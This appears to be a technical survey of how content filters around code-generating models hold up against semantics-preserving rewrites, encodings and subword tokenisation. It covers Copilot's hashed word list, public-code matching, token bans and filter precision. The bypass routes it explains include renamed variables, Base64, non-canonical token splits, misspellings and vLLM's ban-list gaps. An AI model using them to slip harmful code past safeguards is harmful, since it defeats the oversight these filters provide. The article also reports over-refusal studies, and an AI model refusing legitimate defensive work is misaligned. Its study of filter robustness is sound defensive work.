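# Robustness of content filters in code-generating models to tokenisation and encoding

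## What a content filter for a code model reads

A code-generating model is a language model that turns a request in ordinary language, or a half-finished program, into working code. Some only return text to a programmer, while others act as agents that write a program, run it, read the result and continue. A model that can write a backup script can also write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, so companies that offer code models put content filters around them.

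A content filter is any component that reads a request or an output and either passes or blocks it. The simplest filters apply a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, which use a trained model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect harmful outputs or requests for restricted tasks.

Both kinds of filter face a problem specific to code. Programmers can write the same program in many ways, such as with different names, spacing or encoding, and the computer will do the same thing each time. A filter that detects the program in one form may let it through in another.

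### Where the filter sits

A filter on the request runs before the model writes anything, so if it blocks the request, the model generates no harmful code. The request includes more than the message the user types. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results, and text the user never wrote can trigger them.

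A request does not always reveal what the answer will contain. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of commercial models, paired ordinary-looking developer requests with the malicious code that models returned. The code called scam web addresses that nothing in the requests had asked for, so a filter that read only the requests could not have caught these cases.

A filter on the output reads the code itself. When the model sends its answer piece by piece, the filter has to judge an unfinished program. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes blocks that occur before the first word of output and blocks that occur midway. After a midway block, the user keeps the part already sent, and an older model can continue from there. Exchange classifiers judge the output together with the input that led to it.

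A filter can also be a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it generates text, instead of the text itself. Anthropic has built such classifiers, which reuse computations the model performs anyway, and OpenAI added them to its cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.6. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that these filters are in many cases harder to bypass than filters on text, because they are tied to the model's own processing of the answer, though they need calibration and validation first.

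The last position is on the running program, where a monitor checks the program's actions and can stop them. The monitor does not have to infer from the text what the code will do, but it works only where the company controls the machine, so it cannot check code that a user copies and runs at home. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and monitoring of tool use among the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

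All of these differ from a trained refusal, in which the model itself has learned to decline. A company can retune or replace a separate filter without changing the model. Bricken and colleagues explain that Fable 5 returns the stop reason "refusal" both when a classifier blocks a request and when the model declines it. Only an accompanying category, such as "cyber", shows that the classifier blocked the request, and that field can be empty. Anyone who counts refusals without checking the category measures a mixture of filter blocks and model refusals.

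### What counts as harmful code

A filter needs a definition of what to block, and many test sets blur that definition by mixing requests for code, such as a program that records keystrokes, with requests for an explanation of how such programs work. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, separate the two because executable code is ready to use, whereas a person still has to apply knowledge. They label a request CODE if the expected answer is working code that someone could run, and KNOWLEDGE if it is information in natural language. The label depends on the form of the expected answer, whatever verb the request uses, so "Develop a plan to steal confidential data" counts as KNOWLEDGE.

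For the first bank, five language models voted on each of 3,133 prompts, with three votes needed for a label, and 1,554 CODE prompts remained after some cleaning. For a second, larger bank, Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, replaced four of the five judges and drew 6,675 prompts from eight public sets, of which the panel labelled 4,748 CODE and 1,923 KNOWLEDGE and could not settle four. On the prompts common to both banks, the old and new panels gave the same label 94.45% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, although Young and Moody say the panels had no judge in common, so the comparison is a little less independent than they claim. The first paper reported no undecided prompts, while the second counts 98 in that same batch, so the first paper undercounted them. Neither bank's labels were checked against human labels, but the agreement does show that quite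 different language models can apply the distinction consistently.

One hard case was a prompt that asked for a way to obscure what an application does by rearranging its control flow, the order in which its instructions run. Two judges read it as a request for code and three as a request for an explanation.

The distinction also leaves open how to decide which requests are harmful, since every prompt in these banks came from a set already compiled to test harmful requests. A deployed filter has to sort requests without that prior selection. One approach is to list types of malware. MOCHA, a prompt set that Wahed and colleagues published in 2025, has thirteen, including ransomware, keyloggers, worms and spyware. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives the full list. Another approach is to ask how often an activity has a legitimate use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber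 safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* reserves the term "prohibited use" for work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. Below that, IT Brief New Zealand reports, the company distinguishes high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, each with its own response.

Security work is usually dual use, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic writes that "all security capabilities are dual use". Penetration testers, for example, attack a client's systems at the client's request. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how gradually requests can progress from harmless to harmful, using a series about one private codebase. The user first asks for a scan for syntax errors, then a scan for common web vulnerabilities, then an exploit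 for whatever turns up, and finally asks the model to find targets and run the exploit against them. The first request is harmless and the last is most of an attack, but a security team might reasonably want the middle two. Linder and colleagues propose scoring requests on how much of an attack the answer would complete, the harm if the attack succeeded, the expertise the answer supplies, its value to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They present the scores as structured expert judgement and let each organisation decide where to draw the line.

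Models that refuse too broadly hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to three language models while defending live systems in a national competition. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. The models dated from 2024, and the study measured refusals in general rather than separate filters. It also sorted the requests by keyword, so the two groups may differ in more than vocabulary. The keywords alone predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted them well. This suggests the models reacted to how close a request was to harmful subjects, which a defender cannot avoid by choosing other words.

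Evidence on current filters is more anecdotal. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, SC Media quoted a researcher at IBM who said that the model refused even to read a blog post, and another who said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had warned that the filters were stricter than ideal. For professionals, the company checks the person as well as the text. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, offers three tiers of access.

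### One function in several forms

A harmless function shows what a filter has to work with. It takes a number and returns twice that number:

```python
def double(n):
    return n * 2
```

Here is the same function with other names, a comment and a different sum:

```python
def f(x):
    # add the number to itself
    return x + x
```

A filter that reads strings compares characters. These two programs share `def`, `return` and some punctuation. A rule that looks for `double` catches the first program but misses the second, and it would also catch a comment about double-entry bookkeeping.

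Language models, and the classifiers built from them, process text as tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, often parts of words. The word `double` might be one token or two, `dou` and `ble`. Python runs the same function either way, but the classifier receives different numbers.

An encoding represents the same text in a different form. Base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters, turns `return n * 2` into `cmV0dXJuIG4gKiAy`, so a search for `return` finds nothing. The encoded line does nothing by itself, so the proper comparison is between the plain program and one that decodes the line and then runs it. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends that filters handle common encodings, including Base64. Converting every variant to one standard form before checking it is called canonicalisation.

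Behaviour is what a program does when it runs: the result for each input, and any effects on files, networks or other programs. Both versions of the function behave identically on every number. Changing `n * 2` to `n ** 2` adds only one character, but it makes the function square its input instead of doubling it. Squaring and doubling give the same results for 0 and 2, so a test that tried only those inputs would miss the difference.

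### The robustness condition

Renaming `double` to `f` is a semantics-preserving change, an edit that alters the text of a program but not what it does. A robust filter should be indifferent to such edits. Write $B(p)$ for the behaviour of program $p$ and $F(p)$ for the filter's verdict on its text. The condition is then:

$$\text{if } B(p) = B(q), \text{ then } F(p) = F(q).$$

A filter should give the same verdict to any two texts that do the same thing when run. A filter that blocks `double` but passes the equivalent `f`, for example, breaks this rule, and if the program is harmful, a rewritten version gets through.

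This condition is not enough on its own, because a filter that blocks everything satisfies it perfectly. A useful filter must also tell programs apart when the difference in behaviour matters. It can fail at this by lumping different programs together. For example, a rule loose enough to match every text resembling `n * 2` will also match `n ** 2`. Loosening a rule to catch more rewrites of a harmful program tends to block similar harmless programs too, while tightening it to avoid blocking them lets rewrites through.

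The same test applies to requests, if "does the same thing" means "asks for the same action". Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical operations on a company's cloud storage, changing only the preamble. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. Unexpectedly, stating permission also made refusal more likely. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as membership of the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

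Linder and colleagues would ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content, because a malicious user can state any purpose. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards that work out intent, from a longer stretch of conversation if necessary. The first approach has an advantage for a code filter, because the text contains the technical content to be judged. But the filter cannot tell a penetration tester from an attacker who asks for the same exploit, because the program contains no information about the user, however it is written. Under the robustness condition, the filter must not try to make that distinction.

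### Recall, precision and rare events

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Both depend on the collection of texts tested, and recall on one collection may be a poor guide to recall on another. Young and Moody found an example by accident. A service that relayed prompts to one of their judges rejected 123 of the 6,675 prompts before the model received them, apparently through a filter of its own. Of these, 115 came from a single set of 520 prompts, most of them about general harms such as planning violence. The service rejected none of the prompts in a set of 1,995 malicious-code requests disguised as professional ones. It received the prompts inside instructions to label them, so these are not clean recall figures, but the gap between the sets is large.

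Neither measure takes account of how rare harmful requests are. Precision does: it is the share of blocked items that really are harmful. With $b$ for the base rate (the proportion of all requests that are harmful), $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. Both figures sound good. Over a million requests they give:

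| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The filter flags about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, a precision of about 2%. Perfect recall would hardly change this. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise precision to about 16%, and the rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500 for half of the flagged requests to be harmful. These figures depend heavily on the assumed base rate. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the same filter has a precision of 99.5%, so a good score on such a set is a poor guide to what users will experience.

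One remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic describes a two-stage system in which a light classifier screens everything and passes what it flags to a more accurate one, so the first stage can produce more false positives without refusing anyone. With the fallback on Fable 5, a programmer whose harmless request trips the filter can still get an answer from a less capable model.

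## Word lists and exact matching

In 2021, GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, filtered text with a list of forbidden words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list's 1,170 coded entries in the product and worked out which words they stood for.

NYU's *Banned* reports that Copilot would not respond to input or generate output that contained a listed word. The list targeted offensive language rather than malicious code, and Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words". But it also blocked "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. The word "liberal" has an obvious use in a program that counts votes by party, but a word list blocks that use as well as insults.

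### Hash matching

Copilot did not store the words themselves. It stored a hash of each one, a number that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of text. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published the calculation as an add-on for a password-cracking program. In Python it comes to this:

```python
def word_hash(word):
    t = 352960512
    for byte in word.encode():
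        t = ((t * 33) ^ byte) % 2**32
    return t
```

The calculation starts from a fixed number. For each character, it multiplies the running total by 33 and combines the result with the character's numeric code by "exclusive or", which flips a bit of the total wherever the code has a 1. It keeps only the last 32 bits, so every word becomes a number below about 4.3 billion. For "xxx", the totals after each character are 3,057,762,424, 2,121,912,064 and 1,303,621,496. In base 16 the last number is `4db3af78`, which matches Dolan-Gavitt's test value.

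To check a text, the filter cuts it into words, hashes each word and looks for the result among the stored numbers. The same word always gives the same number, so the filter never misses an identical copy. A different string almost always gives a different number:

| Text | Hash |
|---|---|
| `cat` | `4db36096` |
| `car` | `4db36090` |
| `Cat` | `4db2e176` |
| `cats` | `041f7325` |

A filter that tests for equality treats `cat` and `car` as different, even though their hashes are nearly the same because the words differ only in the last letter. A list that contains only "cat" also misses "Cat" and "cats". Converting everything to lower case first fixes "Cat", and adding the plural fixes "cats", but each repair covers only the variation it was written for. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server* gives a harmless example from a chat server, where users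 wrote "Microsl0p", with a zero, and the filter at first let it through.

Two different words can also share a hash, because there are about 850,000 times as many eleven-letter strings as 32-bit numbers. If the hashes spread evenly, though, a random harmless word has only about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of matching one of the list's 1,170 entries. Nearly all the false alarms therefore come from the choice of words on the list.

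GitHub does not appear to have explained why it hashed the list, but it probably wanted to keep slurs out of plain sight in its software. The hashing did little to keep the words secret, because anyone could hash every possible word and compare the results. Dolan-Gavitt, who posts code as moyix, wrote a program that searched all eleven-letter strings on a graphics card, and in September 2021 a commenter reported doing the same search in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Many strings share the right hash, so a person still has to pick out the one that is a word.

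### What counts as a word in code

Code is harder to split into words than ordinary English. English separates words with spaces and punctuation, but programmers join them into identifiers, which in most languages cannot contain spaces. In snake_case an underscore separates the words, as in `my_cat`, and in camelCase a capital letter starts each word after the first, as in `myCat`.

Suppose "cat" is on the list and the filter ignores case. A substring rule flags any string containing those three letters, including `concatenate`, `allocate` and `category`. A whole-word rule requires a boundary on each side. Pattern-matching tools usually treat an underscore as part of a word, so this rule misses `my_cat` as well as `myCat`. A third rule first splits identifiers at underscores and before capital letters, so it flags both.

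| Code | Means a cat? | Substring | Whole word | Split first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `concatenate(a, b)` | no | flag | pass | pass |
| `my_cat` | yes | flag | pass | flag |
| `myCat` | yes | flag | pass | flag |
| `mycat` | yes | flag | pass | pass |
| `cat_id`, a product category | no | flag | pass | flag |
| `cat notes.txt`, a command that prints a file | no | flag | flag | flag |

Splitting handles both standard naming styles. However, it doesn't find "cat" in `mycat`, because the programmer marked no boundary, and it adds a false alarm on `cat_id`, which the whole-word rule did not flag. Abbreviations need special treatment, since splitting before every capital turns `parseHTML` into `parse`, `H`, `T`, `M` and `L`. No way of splitting helps with the last row, because "cat" is a separate word there with a different meaning.

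GitHub used another definition of a word in a 2021 study of how often Copilot recited code from its training data. It counted every bracket and punctuation mark as a word and ignored spaces, tabs and line breaks. An average non-empty line had 10 of these "words", but one short search pattern for a row of numbers had 100. This definition suits a search for long copied passages, where indentation is irrelevant, but a ban on single words needs a different one.

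### Copilot's filters since 2021

It is unclear what became of the word list. The programmer thakkarparth007 reverse-engineered version 1.57 of the Copilot extension, which runs on the user's computer. Before showing a suggestion, the extension ran two checks, which discarded text that repeated itself and text that the user had already typed. Neither check used a word list, though GitHub could have run one on its servers.

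In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where such categories are an ordinary part of the data. The users couldn't see the blocking mechanism and were guessing at how it worked, so their reports are evidence of the blocking but not of its cause.

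In December 2024 GitHub listed five filters on Copilot's output, for toxic language, relevance, code quality, unique identifiers and matches with public code. If a response failed any of them, Copilot cut it short or discarded it. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also describes a filter for hate speech and personal data that runs before the model generates code. Users often could not tell what had set a filter off. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (2024) reported that "Response is blocked by Responsible AI policy" was the open issue with the most votes on Microsoft's feedback site for its Visual Studio programming environment.

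In its 2026 documentation, GitHub describes the filters in broad terms. It defines content filtering, for both editor suggestions and Copilot's agents, as a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content. In May GitHub wrote that Copilot Chat responses from a model supplied by the customer still passed through content filtering, but by August the wording in its *Application card* was "may have content filtering". The card's safety evaluations cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and vulnerable code, but malicious code is not a separate category. The card mentions no word list and gives no error rates, so outsiders can no longer examine the filter as Dolan-Gavitt did in 2021.

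### Matching public code

Copilot's other exact-matching filter detects suggestions that reproduce published code, which may carry licence conditions. Researchers have tested how small changes to the code affect detection.

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) dates the option to June of that year. The option blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. The length requirement avoids many accidental matches. For example, a standard line for starting a program with React, a popular web library, appears word for word in thousands of files because programmers conventionally write it that way.

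Such matches were rare even before the filter. In a 2021 study, GitHub examined 453,780 Python suggestions made to nearly 300 employees and found 473 that shared at least 60 "words" with the training data. After the study's author removed duplicates, repetitive text, standard lists and common idioms, 41 recitations remained, or about one per user every ten weeks. All 41 appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited code in nearly empty files, where it had little context.

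In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested Copilot's filter with a function from the video game Quake that quickly approximates one divided by a square root. When they gave Copilot the function's original opening, it stopped before completing the code. When they translated the variable names into French, it wrote out nearly the same function with French names. Even without such prompting, Copilot sometimes passed the filter when given the beginning of a widely copied text, because it continued with different capitals, small errors or changed whitespace. The whitespace cases were surprising because GitHub said that the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers guessed that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

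GitHub had not published its algorithm, so the team built its own filter, MemFree, for GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to use another token.

MemFree keeps these sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact form of hash matching. It starts as a long row of zeros. To store a sequence, several hash functions each choose a position in the row and set it to 1. To look a sequence up, MemFree checks the same positions. A single 0 proves that the sequence is not stored, while all 1s mean that it probably is. The Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence, but it occasionally flags one that nobody stored. For $N$ sequences and a false positive rate $f$, the number of bits it needs is

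$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2},$$

or about 9.6 bits per sequence when $f$ is 1%. Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times. For about 800 gigabytes of training text, the result took up 1.6 gigabytes.

MemFree prevented nearly all exact copies. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages word for word without the filter, and four with it. Those four had occurred too rarely for the filter to store.

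Near copies were harder to prevent. The researchers measured them with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. Even with no filter, including near copies as much as doubled the number of memorised passages. MemFree blocked every verbatim copy and made outputs less similar to the originals on average, but the model sometimes changed only one token in ten, which produced text that a reader would still recognise as copied.

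The match rate also depended on the language. In the Russian version of one benchmark, 42.9% of the ten-token sequences in the reference answers matched the Bloom filter, compared with 4.7% in the English version. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-Neo's English-based vocabulary, which splits text in other languages into more tokens, so ten tokens cover less text.

Since these experiments, GitHub (2023) has added code referencing to Copilot. This feature can show a programmer where matching code appears and under what licence, instead of blocking it. The lookup must finish in 10 to 20 milliseconds. GitHub later offered the same check to other companies through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service. By June 2026, the check also covered Copilot's cloud agent, which works on tasks by itself.

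GitHub still uses much the same basic method. It compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of its public repositories. It refreshes the index every few months and leaves out private code and code hosted elsewhere. It does not check suggestions in the editor that the programmer has altered. GitHub does not say whether the comparison recognises a copy with new variable names. The 2022 results came from an older model, so they do not show the current miss rate, but a comparison of characters would still miss a renamed copy unless a long enough stretch of code stayed unchanged.

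### Where exact matching works

Word lists take very little compute to run. A single processor core made 10,000 MemFree lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, and the average 50-token output needed about 42 lookups. Lists are also easy to audit, because anyone who can read the entries can see exactly what the filter blocks. Removing "liberal" from a list changes nothing else, whereas retraining a classifier to accept the word may change how it classifies other text.

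Word lists and exact matching work best on strings that become useless if changed, such as access keys. An access key is a long random string that lets a program use an online service, much like a password. A leaked key stops working if one character changes, so there are no rewordings for the filter to miss, although the key can still appear in an encoded form. Keys also suit hashing better than Copilot's words did. With a longer hash, a company can share its list without revealing the keys, because there are far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all.

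A file signature is a hash of an entire known malicious file. It too identifies its target exactly, with practically no false alarms if the hash is long enough. But a program, unlike a key, usually still works after a small edit. Adding a comment to the `double` function changes the file's signature but not the function's output. Malware scanners therefore also use rules that match parts of a file.

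## Subword tokenisation

Scanner rules that match parts of a file compare characters, whereas language models and the classifiers built from them process tokens, the pieces of text that a separate program called the tokeniser produces. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method.

### Byte-pair encoding

BPE learns its vocabulary once, from a large collection of text. It splits the collection into single bytes (an English letter is one byte) and counts every pair of neighbouring pieces. It joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, adds that piece to the vocabulary and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance, often about 100,000 pieces or more.

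Suppose the collection has only 13 words: `print` five times, `int` four times, `in` three times, and `pr`, a programmer's abbreviation for "pull request", once. The vocabulary starts with the five letters `p`, `r`, `i`, `n` and `t`, and grows like this:

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i` + `n` | 12 | `in` |
| 2 | `in` + `t` | 9 | `int` |
| 3 | `p` + `r` | 6 | `pr` |
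| 4 | `pr` + `int` | 5 | `print` |

The tokeniser encodes a text by splitting it into bytes and applying the same four merges in the same order. The word `print` goes from `p r i n t` to `p r in t`, then `p r int`, then `pr int`, and finally the single token `print`. The word `pint`, which was not in the collection, becomes `p` and `int`. Because the order never changes, a string always produces the same tokens, which are called its canonical tokenisation.

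Tokenisers usually don't let a token span two words, but they attach the space between words to the word that follows. So ` print` with a leading space and `print` without one are different tokens with unrelated numbers. Some tokenisers also attach a dot or an opening bracket to the next word, which matters in code, where words often follow punctuation.

### One string, many segmentations

The vocabulary still contains the intermediate pieces `in`, `int` and `pr`, so several token sequences spell `print`. To count them, let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to segment the first $i$ characters of a string $x$, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. The last piece must start somewhere, after character $j$, and everything before it can be segmented in $N(j)$ ways. Adding up the possible starting points gives

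$$N(0) = 1, \qquad N(i) = \sum_{\substack{0 \le j < i \\ x_{j+1} \ldots x_i \in V}} N(j).$$

For `print`, with the nine pieces in the example:

| $i$ | Text so far | Possible last piece | $N(i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `p` | `p` | $N(0) = 1$ |
| 2 | `pr` | `r`, `pr` | $N(1) + N(0) = 2$ |
| 3 | `pri` | `i` | $N(2) = 2$ |
| 4 | `prin` | `n`, `in` | $N(3) + N(2) = 4$ |
| 5 | `print` | `t`, `int`, `print` | $N(4) + N(2) + N(0) = 7$ |

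The seven segmentations are `print`, `pr|int`, `p|r|int`, `pr|in|t`, `p|r|in|t`, `pr|i|n|t` and `p|r|i|n|t`. The first is canonical and the other six are non-canonical.

A string of $n$ characters has at most $2^{n-1}$ segmentations, because each of the $n-1$ gaps between characters is either cut or left intact. For `print`, the maximum is 16. A string reaches the maximum only if every substring is in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies fall well short of this, but the number of segmentations still grows exponentially with length. If `print` has 7 segmentations and appears ten times in a program, those ten words alone allow $7^{10}$ combinations, about 282 million. A filter therefore can't list every segmentation of a program in advance.

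### Same text or changed text

People often lump together three situations that need different remedies.

The same string can reach a model as different tokens, such as `pr|int` instead of `print`. Someone who types text into a chat window cannot cause this, because the service's tokeniser always produces the canonical version. It requires token-level access, which people have when they run an open-weight model on their own machine or use a service that accepts token numbers. A model can also write a non-canonical sequence itself, though this seems to be uncommon in ordinary use. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models consistently answered in correctly formed tokens even when the request was in unusual ones. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that the choice of segmentation alone can weaken the safeguards of open-weight models.

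The tokens can also change because the string itself changes, in which case the tokeniser cuts the new string in its normal way. If a programmer mistypes `print` as `prnt`, the example tokeniser produces `pr|n|t`, three tokens instead of one. That is the canonical tokenisation of `prnt`, so a tokenisation check would find nothing irregular. Anyone typing can cause this, usually by accident. *TokenBreak* (2025), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, found that small changes to a text can make some classifiers misjudge it even though its meaning stays clear.

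In the third case, the filter and the model use different tokenisers. If the filter's tokeniser had learned only the first two merges in the example, it would read `print` as `p|r|int`, while the model reads it as one token. Each version is canonical for its own tokeniser. This mismatch is normal when a company buys a filter or builds one from a different base model.

### Banning tokens during generation

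Some software tries to stop a model from writing certain words by banning their tokens. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token according to the scores. To ban a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity so that it can never be picked. To ban a sequence of tokens, the software blocks the last token only when the model has just written the rest of the sequence.

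*Utilities for Generation*, Hugging Face's manual for part of a widely used library, gives a harmless example of a banned-word list. GPT-2, an older model, continues "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". When "mess" is on the list, it writes "bit of a surprise" instead.

The ban list contains token numbers rather than words. If it contains only the token `print`, the model can still write `pr` and then `int`, and the reader sees `print`. The ban makes this slightly more likely, because removing the canonical tokenisation increases the other six tokenisations' share of the remaining probability. Blocking the word completely would take seven entries, plus more for capitals and for each character that a tokeniser might attach to the front.

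The leading space causes failures in practice. In its manual, Hugging Face warns that a word is tokenised differently with and without a space before it. In one example, a penalty on a surname has no effect in the middle of a sentence until the user adds the space. Hugging Face tells users to encode banned words with a leading space. This suits prose, but in code a word often comes at the start of a line or after a tab, where no space precedes it.

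vLLM, a program that companies use to serve language models, tries to cover both forms. The code in vLLM's *logits process* encodes each banned word once as it stands and once with a space in front. But it adds the second version only if that version starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the first. A word that takes two tokens by itself and one after a space therefore gets onto the list only in its two-token form. In the middle of a sentence, where the model would normally use the single token, the ban does nothing.

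Token bans can also block too much. Banning `print` stops the model from writing `printer` if its tokeniser splits that word into `print` and `er`, because the software has to block `print` before the model generates the next token.

Checking the detokenised text, the characters that the tokens spell, removes the segmentation gap:

```python
banned_tokens = [["print"]]
output = ["pr", "int"]

output in banned_tokens     # False: the sequences differ
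"print" in "".join(output)  # True: the text is the same
```

All seven segmentations spell the same five characters, so a filter that checks those characters gives the same result for each. This holds for any vocabulary, and the filter needs no list of segmentations. MemFree compares sequences of tokens, so it would miss a copied passage that the model had tokenised differently. Running the same lookup on characters would catch the passage.

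Checking the text delays the output, because the software has to hold back a few tokens until it can determine whether they complete a banned word. When it finds one, it can stop the answer or go back and resample. A text check still has every weakness of a word list.

### How well models read unusual segmentations

A trained classifier has no list to match, so its robustness to different token splits depends on whether it interprets `pr|int` as accurately as `print`. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability in three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), using 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. They gave each model the same questions in three forms: canonical tokens, a random segmentation of those tokens into smaller ones, and one token per character. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model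 kept.

| Model | Random segmentation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The researchers call this surprisingly robust because the models had never trained on such sequences. A later paper on the same problem cites their results as evidence that random segmentations generally reduce performance significantly. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the second is probably more useful to someone building a filter. If a filter with 95% recall lost the same proportion as Qwen did on random segmentations, its recall would fall to about 89%, and it would miss about 11 harmful items in 100 instead of 5.

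The averages also overstate how well the weaker models did, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%. On one set of easy science questions, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with character tokens, which is not far above guessing. Scores generally dropped further as the segmentation became finer. Models with better normal scores kept more of their performance, so current models may do better than these three, which date from 2024, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

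Unusual segmentations sometimes improved Llama's accuracy. In a test similar to a code filter's task, Llama read a piece of code and chose the correct description from four. Over 4,800 questions in six programming languages, it was right 68.6% of the time with canonical tokens and 82.9% with one token per character. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes `100|000|0`. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A filter could reread a suspicious program one character at a time, but this would take several times as many tokens, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on filters.

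#### Where the ability comes from

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue all kinds of text. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of two model families saved after each stage, giving them requests split into single characters. The pretrained versions produced near-gibberish such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At best, 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

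The team fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways to find out which part of that stage mattered. With the normal procedure, 79% of the model's words were common English words. The ability remained when the model also learned to predict the requests, and when a plain question-and-answer layout replaced the usual chat format. The figure fell to 7% without any marker between request and answer. It was 18% when the format was kept but filled with answers cut in two, so the model learned only to continue a text. The model apparently has to learn that the request and the answer are separate turns.

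The proposed explanation is that both kinds of model understand the words but take them for misspellings. A pretrained model continues in the same style, misspellings included, while a fine-tuned model writes a normal answer whatever the request looks like. Two further tests support this. The pretrained model could repeat a word given in unusual tokens 90.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 92.0%. They scored 48.2% and 55.8% when asked to tell a misspelled word from a correct word in unusual tokens, where guessing gives 50%.

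So the model can already recognise the words after pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer sensibly. This is fairly encouraging for classifiers, which have to recognise what they read but don't have to write fluent text. However, repeating a single word is much easier than judging a program, so the result may not carry over.

### Retokenising and matching tokenisers

When a string arrives in non-canonical tokens, the simplest remedy is to convert all input back into text and tokenise it again, so that both the filter and the model receive the canonical version. A filter that receives text and uses its own tokeniser already has this protection, but the model lacks it if the service still passes on the original token numbers. The service should therefore retokenise the input before passing it to either.

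Geh and colleagues point out that retokenising loses information, because in many vocabularies several token numbers decode to the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. This is less serious for a filter than it sounds. Many of the pairs are probably fragments of characters that take several bytes, such as Chinese characters or emoji. Each fragment decodes to the same placeholder symbol by itself, but the fragments are distinct bytes, and decoding the whole sequence together produces the right character. Where two numbers do stand for the same text, retokenising replaces both with the canonical one, which is what a filter builder wants. Control tokens, such as the marker that opens a user's turn, need more care, because ordinary text that looks like a marker must not turn into a working one.

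Streamed output is harder to retokenise because the canonical tokenisation of an unfinished word can change. For example, the next letter may turn `in` into `int`. A filter that retokenises as the model writes has to redo at least the last word each time new text arrives, or wait until the word ends.

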